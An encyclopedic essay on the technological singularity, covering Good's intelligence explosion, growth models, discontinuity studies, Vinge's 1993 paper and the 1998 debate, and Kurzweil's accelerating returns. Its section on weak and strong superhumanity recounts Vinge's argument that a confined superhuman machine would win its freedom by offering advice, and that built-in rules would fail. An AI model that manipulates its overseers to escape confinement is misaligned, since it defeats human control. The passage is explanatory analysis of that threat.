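# The Technological Singularity: the forecast that strong AI will cause a break in history

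## What the Technological Singularity means

The Technological Singularity is a forecast break in history, after which earlier trends and models no longer predict events. Most writers who expect it think machines more intelligent than people will cause it. Such machines would take over invention, including the invention of still better machines, and change would become too fast for people to plan for. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its best-known form in a 1993 paper, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a wide public in 2005. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity had arrived. Whether he was right depends largely on what the word means. *An overview of models of technological singularity*, by the futures researcher Anders Sandberg, counted nine meanings in use.

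### Von Neumann and Good

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is in an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam paraphrased the conversation in one sentence, without giving a date or mechanism or mentioning machines.

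The British statistician Irving John Good brought machines into the idea of a singularity. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often leave out this condition when they quote the passage.

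The idea was not entirely new in 1965. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists a 1951 text in which Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and eventually take control, and a 1959 text by Good. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had also reached the same conclusion by comparing costs. Good thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times that expense, one could probably build the equivalent of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, the equivalent of the baby Newton, which people could then educate and ask for a better and cheaper design. The 1965 paper similarly argues that if a machine of ordinary human ability is possible at all, one could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for double the money. Good was answering people who saw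 no point in building a machine as clever as a human being when having a child is cheaper. If these cost estimates are right, the human level is not a natural stopping place. But they were guesses, and the argument that progress will run quickly past the human level depends on them.

In 1962 Good guessed that the machine would be built in 1978, and in 1965 Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build it within the twentieth century, but nobody did. Good was more accurate about how it would be built, predicting a very large artificial neural network with high linguistic ability, taught partly by positive and negative reinforcement. This fairly describes the leading AI systems of 2026, except for Good's suggestion that the artificial neurons might communicate by miniature radio.

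### Strong AI, and the argument in steps

Later writers mostly replaced "ultraintelligent machine" with "strong AI" or "superintelligence". In the singularity literature, strong AI means machine intelligence that performs at or above the human level on all intellectual tasks. The philosopher John Searle used the term in 1980 for a different claim, that a suitably programmed computer has a mind and understands things. Searle rejected that claim, arguing that a person who knows no Chinese could follow rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and return sensible answers without understanding any of them. Because his argument is about understanding rather than performance, a person can accept it and still expect machines to become better at design than any human engineer.

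In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set the objection aside in this way, by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. Systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. Chalmers also distinguished three grades: AI, at least as intelligent as an average human; AI+, more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and AI++, as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

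With the gaps filled in, Good's argument goes as follows.

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine will be able to design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed this machine, so it will be able to design a machine better than itself.
5. Each better machine will be able to do the same in its turn, and will do it.
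6. Therefore machine intelligence will climb far beyond human intelligence.

Chalmers supplied the fourth step, which Good had left unstated. He also added an exception for "defeaters", his term for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a nuclear war or a decision to prevent the research.

The argument is weakest between the fifth step and the conclusion. A series can rise at every step and still stay under a ceiling, since gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on never add up to more than 20. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink too fast, and the definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't guarantee that. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that gains usually do shrink, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion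 inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. The research productivity behind Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer hardware capacity, fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014.

However, the doublings of Moore's law continued throughout because companies kept adding more labour and money. Thorstad regards that as unsustainable, and for human researchers it probably is. Machine researchers differ because people can copy a trained machine but not a trained engineer. The dispute is therefore about whether machines add to the supply of researchers faster than ideas become harder to find, and Good's reasoning alone is not enough to settle it.

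### What the word borrows from mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. For example, the function 1/x equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but has no value at x = 0. If x is the time left until some date and the function describes the level of technology, the formula reaches infinity on that date, which is called a finite-time singularity. Von Neumann's phrase, if Ulam remembered it exactly, was "essential singularity", which has a narrower technical meaning. Arbitrarily close to an essential singularity, a function takes almost every value instead of settling into a climb towards infinity. Nobody can now tell whether von Neumann intended this meaning.

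In general relativity, a singularity is where the equations give infinite curvature, as they do at the centre of a black hole. Most physicists take this as a sign that the theory no longer works there. Sandberg interprets growth formulas similarly. If a formula predicts that technology will become infinite at some date, he takes that as a sign of where factors missing from the model will start to matter. Futurists also borrowed the idea of the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from inside which no signal can escape. People who use "singularity" to mean a limit to foresight have borrowed the wrong term, because the horizon is what blocks the view.

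### Three claims that come apart

Sandberg's nine meanings are these:

| Type | What the singularity is |
|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Exponential or faster growth of technology |
| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of technology |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still, in a strong feedback loop |
| D. Superintelligence | The arrival of smarter-than-human minds |
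| E. Prediction horizon | A point past which people cannot foresee events |
| F. Phase transition | A shift to a new form of organisation |
| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection that ends in a crisis |
| H. Inflexion point | The moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow |
| I. Infinite progress | A rate of progress that becomes infinite in finite time |

Most of the literature on the technological singularity makes at least one of three claims. The first is that change accelerates, the second is that superhuman intelligence sets off a runaway process, and the third is that the future beyond some point is unpredictable. Writers, including Vinge, often assert all three, and all three may well come true together. But some of the models that Sandberg reviewed include one without the others.

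A model by the economist Robin Hanson illustrates acceleration alone. Once computers in the model become cheap enough to replace workers, economic output doubles in months instead of years. No machine in the model designs a smarter machine, and Hanson did not assume that technology improves faster when the economy grows faster. The model's future can also be calculated, including wages, which fall along with the price of computers.

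A runaway can be predictable, and it doesn't require the world at large to accelerate. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff modelled one confined to computer science. Human-level machines join the research community, the larger community makes computing get cheaper faster, and cheaper computing buys more machine researchers. If the first year's spending, at starting prices, buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has, the formula reaches infinity in under five years. With a hundredth of that spending, it takes a little over 21 years. Even the arrival of superhuman machines doesn't require acceleration. Suppose machine ability rises from zero by one point a year and all humans fall between 95 and 105. For 95 years little seems to happen, and then machines go from below the least able human to above the most able within about a decade. Sandberg calls this a linear takeover.

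Finally, unpredictability can arise without either growth or intelligent machines. In a model by Hamacher, producers choose how much to make based on the last price, and that amount determines the next price. For some supply and demand curves, the system is chaotic, so tiny errors in knowledge of the present grow exponentially and forecasts fail beyond a certain horizon.

These claims need different evidence. Forecasters who plot centuries of data on inventions or output test only the first. Sandberg remarks that such data probably cannot support or undermine the claims about an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon.

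### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

"Accelerating" is ambiguous. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time stays the same. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. An S-curve looks exponential at first, then levels off at a limit. In the following table, all three start at 1 and initially grow by 10 percent a year, and the S-curve has a limit of 10.

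| Year (t) | Exponential: e^(0.1t) | Hyperbolic: 10/(10 − t) | S-curve: 10/(1 + 9e^(−t/9)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.62 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 | 2.32 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.52 |
| 20 | 7.39 | no meaningful value | 5.06 |
| 50 | 148 | no meaningful value | 9.66 |

For the first ten years, the exponential and the S-curve stay within about 8 percent of each other, a gap that ordinary noise in the data could hide. By year 50 they differ by a factor of fifteen. An exponential that fits past growth well is therefore poor evidence that growth has no ceiling. The hyperbola first doubles after five years, then after another two and a half, then after another one and a quarter, and so doubles infinitely many times within ten years.

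In Chalmers's "speed explosion," engineers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and the engineers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit within four years, though physical limits would stop the process somewhere. More generally, if knowledge X grows at the rate gX^φ, where g is a constant, then X grows exponentially when φ = 1 and reaches infinity at a finite date when φ is even slightly above 1.

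The forecast depends heavily on the choice of growth model. By Thorstad's figures, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2 percent a year, twenty years if it doubled every two years, and less than eighteen months in a hyperbolic model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Thorstad objects that the fast modes must persist across many orders of magnitude, and that fast growth so far cannot show that they will. Sandberg is more tolerant of hyperbolic models, since a model that ends in an impossible infinity may still describe the years before it accurately.

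### Discontinuities

None of these curves jumps before the hyperbola's final date. A discontinuity, by contrast, is progress far above the past trend. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies by the research group AI Impacts, last updated substantially in 2020, measures discontinuities in years of earlier progress. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new device takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counts ten to a hundred years as moderate and a hundred or more as large, and calls a case robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand well outside it.

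The researchers examined 38 trends and found large, robust discontinuities in 12 of them, or 32 percent. There were 14 discontinuities in all, produced by ten events. The 32 percent figure is an upper bound on how common such jumps are, because the researchers sought out trends that seemed likely to contain one. The essay *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a rough estimate of 4 technologies in 50, with the caveat that this may also be too high.

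Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) notes that over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. The first atomic bombs reached about 4,500 times the power of TNT. Other cases depend heavily on how progress is measured. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, was some two thousand years ahead of trend for a short message, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so anything longer than about 1,400 words would have crossed faster by ship.

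The choice of growth curve matters as much. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was some 400 years early against an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola that would reach infinite size in the late 1860s, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbolic trend did not continue, and Grace writes that, by many measures, it took forty years for anyone to build a larger ship than the *Great Eastern*.

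AI Impacts also checked two milestones in AI for jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It found none in the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. It also found none in image recognition error rates when AlexNet, a neural network, won the field's main competition in 2012, though only two earlier years of results were available to establish the trend.

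## Vernor Vinge's 1993 paper

Vernor Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, according to an interview with him in the *Singularity* entry of the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. In a January 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He thought this already troubled some science fiction writers, who could not set a realistic story more than a century ahead unless a nuclear war happened in between, because the world would otherwise be unintelligible.

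Vinge made the full argument ten years later, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. The thirty years ended in March 2023. He also wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

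### Four routes and one hardware trend

Vinge saw four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

1. Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a superhuman entity.
3. The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
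4. Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, but they would need to be independent for that to follow. The first three all rely on better computer hardware, and in notes he added to the paper in 2003, which appear in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he remarked that the fourth does too, indirectly. If hardware had stalled in the 1990s, progress on all four would have slowed.

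Vinge's dates also depend on hardware. He described a workshop held by the company Thinking Machines in August 1992, where participants disagreed about how far computers were from matching the human brain. A minority thought the largest machines were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Most agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a factor of a thousand takes 15 years and a factor of ten billion takes 50, so hardware would match the brain between 2007 and 2042.

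Vinge's window for superhuman intelligence, 2005 to 2030, falls just inside Moravec's range for hardware parity with the brain, which runs from 2002 to 2032 when counted from 1992. This overlap fits poorly with Vinge's own expectation that the software would take many false starts, and that self-aware machines would arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain.

### The rise of humans, and the runaway

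Vinge explained why superhuman intelligence would change so much by comparing it with the rise of humans among the animals. Animals adapt and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests a design by letting its owner live or die. People can simulate the results of an action in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution does. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would leave people about as far behind as people have left the other animals.

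The comparison gives a reason to expect faster progress, but it doesn't show how much faster. A simulation's accuracy is limited by the simulator's knowledge of the world, and some of that knowledge comes from experiments that can't be sped up.

Vinge followed Good's argument that machines would design better machines, and added that each generation would arrive sooner than the last. He called this "an exponential runaway", but a process that speeds up with every round is faster than exponential. He expected it to outpace any earlier technical revolution and to begin unexpectedly, perhaps even for the researchers involved, who might think they were only adjusting some parameters. He also rejected Good's hope for a docile machine, arguing that a machine that intelligent would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He thought human extinction was possible,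 but wasn't sure it was the most frightening outcome, given the many ways people treat animals.

Vinge argued that if the Singularity can happen, it will. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, he reasoned, so those who forbid one ensure that someone else gets it first. Even if all the world's governments understood the threat and feared it, the work would continue. He thought people were free only to set the initial conditions. His argument is good against a ban by one country but much weaker against a ban that the main competitors agree on and can verify, and he did not examine whether they could achieve one.

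Competition might also bring about the case Vinge feared most. In the 2003 notes, he imagined two states racing towards superhuman power with separate secret projects. Decades' worth of espionage would be squeezed into the last few hours, and people would give up all control to machines with some very destructive goal.

### Why technical riches were not enough

Von Neumann had spoken of a singularity without mentioning machines, and Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he wrote, there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He was drawing on the biologist Gunther Stent, who in 1969 had predicted a golden age that would also be the end of progress. Stent had said that the development of transhuman intelligence would break his projections.

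The argument is that people have to design new technology, fit it together with everything else and find out what it is for. If their minds stay the same while the technology grows more complex, invention slows down however good the tools are. In 1998, Vinge applied this argument to nanotechnology, the construction of objects molecule by molecule. He wrote that without superintelligence, even nanotechnology would not lead to a singularity, because the tools and design problems would become so complex that overall progress would level off.

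Hanson disputed the premise because groups of people already understand things and manage systems that no single person could. He saw no reason why the limits of one mind should halt progress. History so far supports Hanson, since no single engineer understands the whole of a modern airliner. But Thorstad documents that each advance needs more and more researchers, which is what one would expect if Vinge were partly right.

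### Weak and strong superhumanity

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge replied by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would experience nearly two years for each minute the masters experienced. Vinge argued that sooner or later the prisoner would think of helpful advice that would also lead to freedom. He didn't think it would work to build strict rules into the machine either, as Isaac Asimov did with the robots in his stories. He believed that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine plainly less able than an unrestricted one, which competitors would then prefer.

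Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind of human quality that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind of a different quality. He admitted that it was hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like. If a dog's mind ran at very high speed, he suggested, a thousand years of dog life would probably not add up to a single human insight, but something different might happen if the mind were cleverly rewired first. The closest he came to describing strongly superhuman beings was to say that they would exchange thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows, and that they could copy and merge parts of themselves and grow or shrink to suit the problem. He doubted that ideas of good and evil, which assume separate and unchanging minds, would fit such beings.

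Vinge's argument about confinement requires only weak superhumanity, meaning a human-like mind that runs faster. His claim that nobody can foresee what comes afterwards requires strong superhumanity, because people can still understand a fast human mind. His best evidence was the trend in hardware, which by itself gives only speed, so it supported the weak kind.

### Intelligence amplification

The second and third routes are forms of what Vinge called intelligence amplification, or IA, in which people become more capable through networks and closer links to computers. He thought IA was very likely easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. He suggested research on teams of people and computers, and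 on direct links into the brain, which might help stroke patients. He also suggested experiments that would give the developing brains of animal embryos access to simulated neural structures.

Vinge had hoped to show that intelligence amplification (IA) was safer, but concluded that he couldn't. One reader of his draft pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Human aggression evolved over millions of years, and a machine designed from scratch might be kinder. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, still saw one advantage in IA. It might let researchers keep up with events near the runaway and so retain some control over them.

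Chess has provided a small test of IA. Vinge proposed that tournaments admit teams of a person and a computer, then reread Good's 1965 paper and found that Good had proposed the same thing. Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading player, took up the idea in 1998, and for some years such teams played better than either partner alone. Today's programs are so strong that a human partner adds little. In chess, then, IA was a stage on the way to machines that play without human help. The wider record up to 2026 looks similar, because the largest gains since 1993 have come from the first of Vinge's four routes.

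For a while, Vinge expected the transition to be very sudden and to start in vast numbers of small linked processors scattered through everyday objects. He ranked this first among the possibilities in September 1998. Vinge (2010) treated it as a separate route and called it "Digital Gaia". The leading AI systems of 2026 instead run in large data centres.

### The signs Vinge told people to watch for

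To his credit, Vinge also named signs to look for before the date he forecast, since a dated forecast can only fail once its date has passed. The first sign was the automation of higher and higher kinds of work. Vinge wrote that an ever smaller elite would do the productive work, and that the old predictions of true technological unemployment would finally come true. In 1998 he made the test stricter by requiring that the unemployment be persistent and not just the result of jobs moving to new sectors.

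The automation has reached work that few people in 1993 expected machines to do soon. AI systems draft reports, translate, prove theorems and write most of the program code at the leading AI companies. Mass unemployment has been much slower to follow. In early 2023, the American unemployment rate fell to 3.4 percent, its lowest since 1969, and it stayed below 5 percent through 2025.

The second sign was that ideas would spread faster, and that even radical ones would soon seem ordinary. When Vinge began writing, it was easy to come up with ideas that took decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 the delay seemed to him more like eighteen months. He conceded that he might just be losing his imagination with age. The delay seems hard to measure, and his own idea spread more slowly, taking more than twenty years to get from the 1982 panel to Kurzweil's large readership. However, he also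 expected the idea of the Singularity to become commonplace as the event approached, and it is now commonplace.

Other signs would count against Vinge's forecast. If neurons were far more powerful than most people thought, or if machine minds were impossible for some other reason, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the complicated design work that further progress required. The world would end up with very powerful hardware but no machine minds.

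The clock speeds of ordinary processors stopped rising around 2005, roughly when Vinge had said hardware progress might level off, because faster chips ran too hot. But manufacturers put more processors side by side, and total performance kept growing. The fastest supercomputers passed a trillion operations per second at the end of 1996, a thousand times that in 2008 and a million times in 2022. The first thousandfold gain took about eleven and a half years and the second fourteen, so the doubling time lengthened from about 14 months to about 17. Part of the growth came from spending more money on bigger machines. Even so, growth slowed only slightly and did not level off in the way Vinge described. In 2010 he judged that hardware was still on Moravec's schedule. Continued growth supports his forecast less than a levelling off would have undermined it, since hardware can improve for decades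 without anyone learning how to make a mind out of it.

By 2003 Vinge thought the strongest argument against him was that engineers might have all the hardware they need and still fail to organise it, and that his paper had missed this. He half-jokingly expressed the worry as "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", according to which the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Ten doublings of hardware power, a factor of about a thousand, would then add only ten equal steps to what software can do.

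Vinge had already said in 1998 what would indicate whether the Singularity was coming. If building software remained deterministic engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Law. If the most powerful machines came to rely on non-deterministic methods that resembled biology, the Singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years those machines might be best described in animal terms. In a later talk, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) included neural networks among such methods and described programming as training or teaching.

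This was his best forecast. The neural network AlexNet arrived in 2012, fourteen years after his remark, and since then developers have trained the leading AI systems instead of programming their behaviour line by line. The Counterpoint may still be partly true, because developers have achieved many of the improvements since 2012 by multiplying the computing power they use, which is roughly what a logarithmic law would require.

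Vinge, who died in March 2024, still thought the window reasonable in 2003 and kept to it in 2010, when he described the event as the creation of beings who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". By that description, it has not happened as of December 2026. The best AI systems are better than nearly everyone at some intellectual tasks and worse than a competent professional at others. Four years of the window remain, and nothing so far makes it look unreasonable, unlike Good's guess of 1978.

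### The 1998 debate

Robin Hanson wanted a discussion that stayed on Vinge's version of the Singularity long enough to test it, because conversations on the subject tended to wander. He invited 34 people to comment (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Thirteen did, but Good and Stent, who were also invited, did not. Vinge answered each commenter, and an open discussion followed from 6 to 20 September on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. In his answers, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that once it exists, progress will be "qualitatively less understandable" than before.

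Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer, objected that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, and that such a term is always present. He meant that nothing works perfectly, since power fails, parts break, and the people left behind may be angry. He thought most of humanity would take no part in the event and barely notice it.

Benford is right about the mathematics. If a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at the rate x², it reaches infinity at time 1. If a small resistance reduces the rate to x² − 0.001x³, x can never pass 1,000. But it still grows almost as suddenly, reaching 2 at about time 0.5 and 900 just after time 1. A larger resistance would leave less of this sudden growth, but nobody in the debate had a way to estimate how large the resistance would be. Vinge agreed that nothing would become infinite and said he had never meant otherwise. He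 disagreed with Benford only about dependence, because he expected the new beings to have their own infrastructure before long.

The deeper dispute was about timing. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, observed that most thoughtful people would accept the prospect of superhuman machines and a barely imaginable world if these had a billion years to arrive. Vinge expected the machines within decades and the transformation within a few years after that. The only support Hanson found for this timing was Vinge's comparison with evolution, which Hanson took to mean that progress speeds up when the processors involved run faster. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress.

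Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the open discussion, suggested that computers did not yet add much to the world's total brainpower, and that their growth would become noticeable once they supplied most of it. Hanson replied that even if total computing power drove the whole economy, output would double perhaps every two years. That is about 41 percent a year, much faster than the world economy has ever grown, but still not obviously what Vinge was describing.

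Max More, a philosopher and a leading Extropian, disputed the same point on different grounds. He had no doubt that people would build AI with human-level ability, but he did not see why greater ability should quickly follow. Humans already have human-level intelligence, and their cognitive scientists have not found a way to increase it. A very fast thinker would still have to wait for experiments, and would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

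Vinge barely changed his view of how fast the transition would be, and he added little to his case. He said he still expected a very fast transition, or "hard takeoff", but hoped for a slow one, or "soft takeoff", because it would be much safer. In 2005 he wrote that a hard takeoff might take less than a hundred hours and give no clear warning, while a soft one would take years, and even its beginning and end would be open to debate. In a 2008 essay, part of which Gizmodo reprinted, he gave two reasons for thinking a hard takeoff possible. One was the speed of malicious programs such as the Slammer worm, which spread across the internet within minutes in 2003. The other was again the rise of humans. Neither reason is strong, because a worm copies itself without getting any cleverer, and early humans, though far quicker than natural selection, still took tens of thousands of years to transform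 the planet.

So far, Hanson and More have been closer to right on this question. AI has advanced publicly over many years, and progress has depended on money, chips and data centres, much as More predicted. The dispute between Altman and others over whether the Singularity has now begun fits Vinge's description of a soft takeoff rather well. AI could still accelerate suddenly, but the comparison with human evolution gives no way to predict when.

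### Does the wall across the future stand?

In his 1993 paper, Vinge wrote that writers of technically careful science fiction felt "an opaque wall across the future". He went further in *Wired* in January 1995, calling things past the Singularity "completely unknowable". He noted with some surprise that more commentators objected to this claim than to anything else, since in earlier conversations people had mostly doubted that machines could reach the human level at all.

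Nick Bostrom pointed out that if nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody has a reason to prefer one way of getting there to another. He thought some things could be known. In his view, people will build the first superintelligence, so it will have the values they give it, unless they make a serious mistake, and those values will largely determine what the world becomes. Hanson objected to a comparison Vinge liked, in which humans would understand their successors about as well as goldfish understand humans. He argued that people, unlike goldfish, can think abstractly, so somebody could explain to them a great deal about minds more capable than their own.

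Finney granted that people might be like insects beside posthumans, the beings who would come after humans. But he pointed out that a butterfly, which understands nothing about people, still behaves as if it had a rough model of the world in which a large moving animal is something to avoid. Since people do sometimes catch butterflies, the model is correct as far as it goes. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have done even better by living off humans. In the same way, people might predict the features of posthuman behaviour that matter to them and miss everything else.

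The argument counts against the claim of "completely unknowable", but it is less reassuring than it seems. Natural selection produced the butterfly's model over countless generations of butterflies and predators, while people would meet posthumans without any such preparation. Finney's examples are also species that survived. Many others had equally good models of their surroundings, which became useless when humans arrived and changed those surroundings.

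Vinge admitted that he had no decisive answer to Hanson, but said he still leaned towards the strong claim by intuition. He was prepared to defend only the milder claim that progress would be of a different kind and harder to know. He had even come to find it plausible that the conscious part of a superhuman being would be not much deeper than a person and would rely on extraordinarily good intuition from everything beneath it. Hanson accepted that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, but couldn't see why he still liked the word.

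Several people on the list proposed "horizon" as a better term than "singularity", because a horizon moves with the traveller, and people who grew more intelligent would see further. Vinge answered that the change might be too great for anyone to go through it and remain the same person.

Vinge's own paper predicts that superhuman machines would escape confinement and that their minds would merge and divide, so the wall cannot literally mean that nothing can be known about them. Foresight is still limited, and how limited depends on what people know about the new minds' goals. Someone playing against a strong chess program cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will win, only because they know it is trying to win. Similarly, if people had chosen and checked a superhuman mind's goals, they could foresee a good deal about the outcome but little about how the mind would achieve it.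 If they did not know its goals, they would have only the laws of physics and rough guesses.

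## Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, 2001 and 2005

Ray Kurzweil began studying technology trends to time his inventions, which included scanners, reading machines for blind people and speech recognition software. He had noticed that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong. An inventor has to design for the components and prices that will exist when the product is finished, so he collected data on computers, memory and communications to predict them. He came to think that they all followed one pattern. "The Law of Accelerating Returns" (Kurzweil, 2001) set out the theory in an essay, and *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) expanded it into a book of more than six hundred pages. Kurzweil reasoned mainly from graphs, whereas Vinge had reasoned mainly from what a superhuman mind could do.

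### Linear and exponential expectations

Kurzweil thought most forecasters look at how much changed in the past ten years and assume the next ten will bring roughly as much change. He called this the "intuitive linear" view, as opposed to his own "historical exponential" view. The mistake is easy to make because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight.

The human genome was one of Kurzweil's best examples. In 1990, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and many doubted that anyone could finish within fifteen years. But if output doubles every year, getting from one ten-thousandth to the whole takes a little over thirteen years, and the project finished in 2003.

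Kurzweil attributed the growth to feedback. Engineers use today's computers to design better ones, so computing power and knowledge increase each other, which produces ordinary exponential growth. In a second feedback loop, people spend more on improving computing as it gets cheaper, so the growth rate itself rises exponentially. This "double" exponential grows faster than an ordinary one but, unlike a hyperbola, does not reach infinity at a finite date. He also treated technology as a continuation of biological evolution, which had been speeding up in the same way for billions of years.

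### The arithmetic of twenty thousand years

Kurzweil's best-known claim is that the 21st century will bring about twenty thousand years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumed that the rate doubles every decade. His total comes out if each decade counts at the rate it ends with:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

In a talk, Kurzweil (2005), in *Kurzweil's Law*, gave 10,000 years for the first nine decades, which fits the same sum without its last term. Half of the century's progress would therefore come in the 2090s. The same method gives the whole 20th century only 20 years of progress, a thousand times less. If the rate rises smoothly instead of in steps, the total is somewhat lower:

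∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

Kurzweil's estimate of progress in the 21st century depends heavily on how quickly he assumes the rate of progress doubles. In the notes to *The Singularity Is Near*, he derives the doubling time from how long new communications technologies took to reach a quarter of the American population. Radio took 31 years and the World Wide Web took seven. Over the 94 years between their introductions, adoption times fell by an average of 1.6 percent a year. Kurzweil instead compared only the mobile phone and the Web and got 7.4 percent a year, which halves adoption times about every nine years. At the long-run average, halving takes 43 years, and the 21st century would bring about 250 years of progress instead of twenty thousand.

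ChatGPT offers a rough test. The Web, introduced in 1991, took seven years to reach a quarter of Americans. If adoption times had kept shrinking at Kurzweil's rate, a product launched in late 2022 would have reached that share in about eight months. At the long-run average rate, it would have taken about four years. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and 15 months later, in February 2024, the Pew Research Center found that 23 percent of American adults had tried it. That is closer to Kurzweil's figure, but trying a free website on a phone one already owns is much easier than buying a radio in the 1920s, and adoption speed is at best one part of progress.

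The claim does badly on other measures. *How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that if progress had always doubled every ten years, there would have been as much between 1992 and 2002 as in all of earlier human history. Kurzweil could answer that doubling used to take longer. But his own calculation still puts as much progress in the 1990s as in the previous nine decades of the century combined, which included antibiotics, jet aircraft and the computer.

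A 2005 column in TCS Daily used the claim to forecast productivity growth. If innovation drives productivity and doubles every decade, annual productivity growth should rise from 3.5 percent to 7 percent in the decade to 2015 and 14 percent in the decade to 2025. American labour productivity actually grew by between 1 and 2 percent a year in both decades. Kurzweil has long argued that such statistics miss improvements in quality, and they probably miss some, but the gap is very large.

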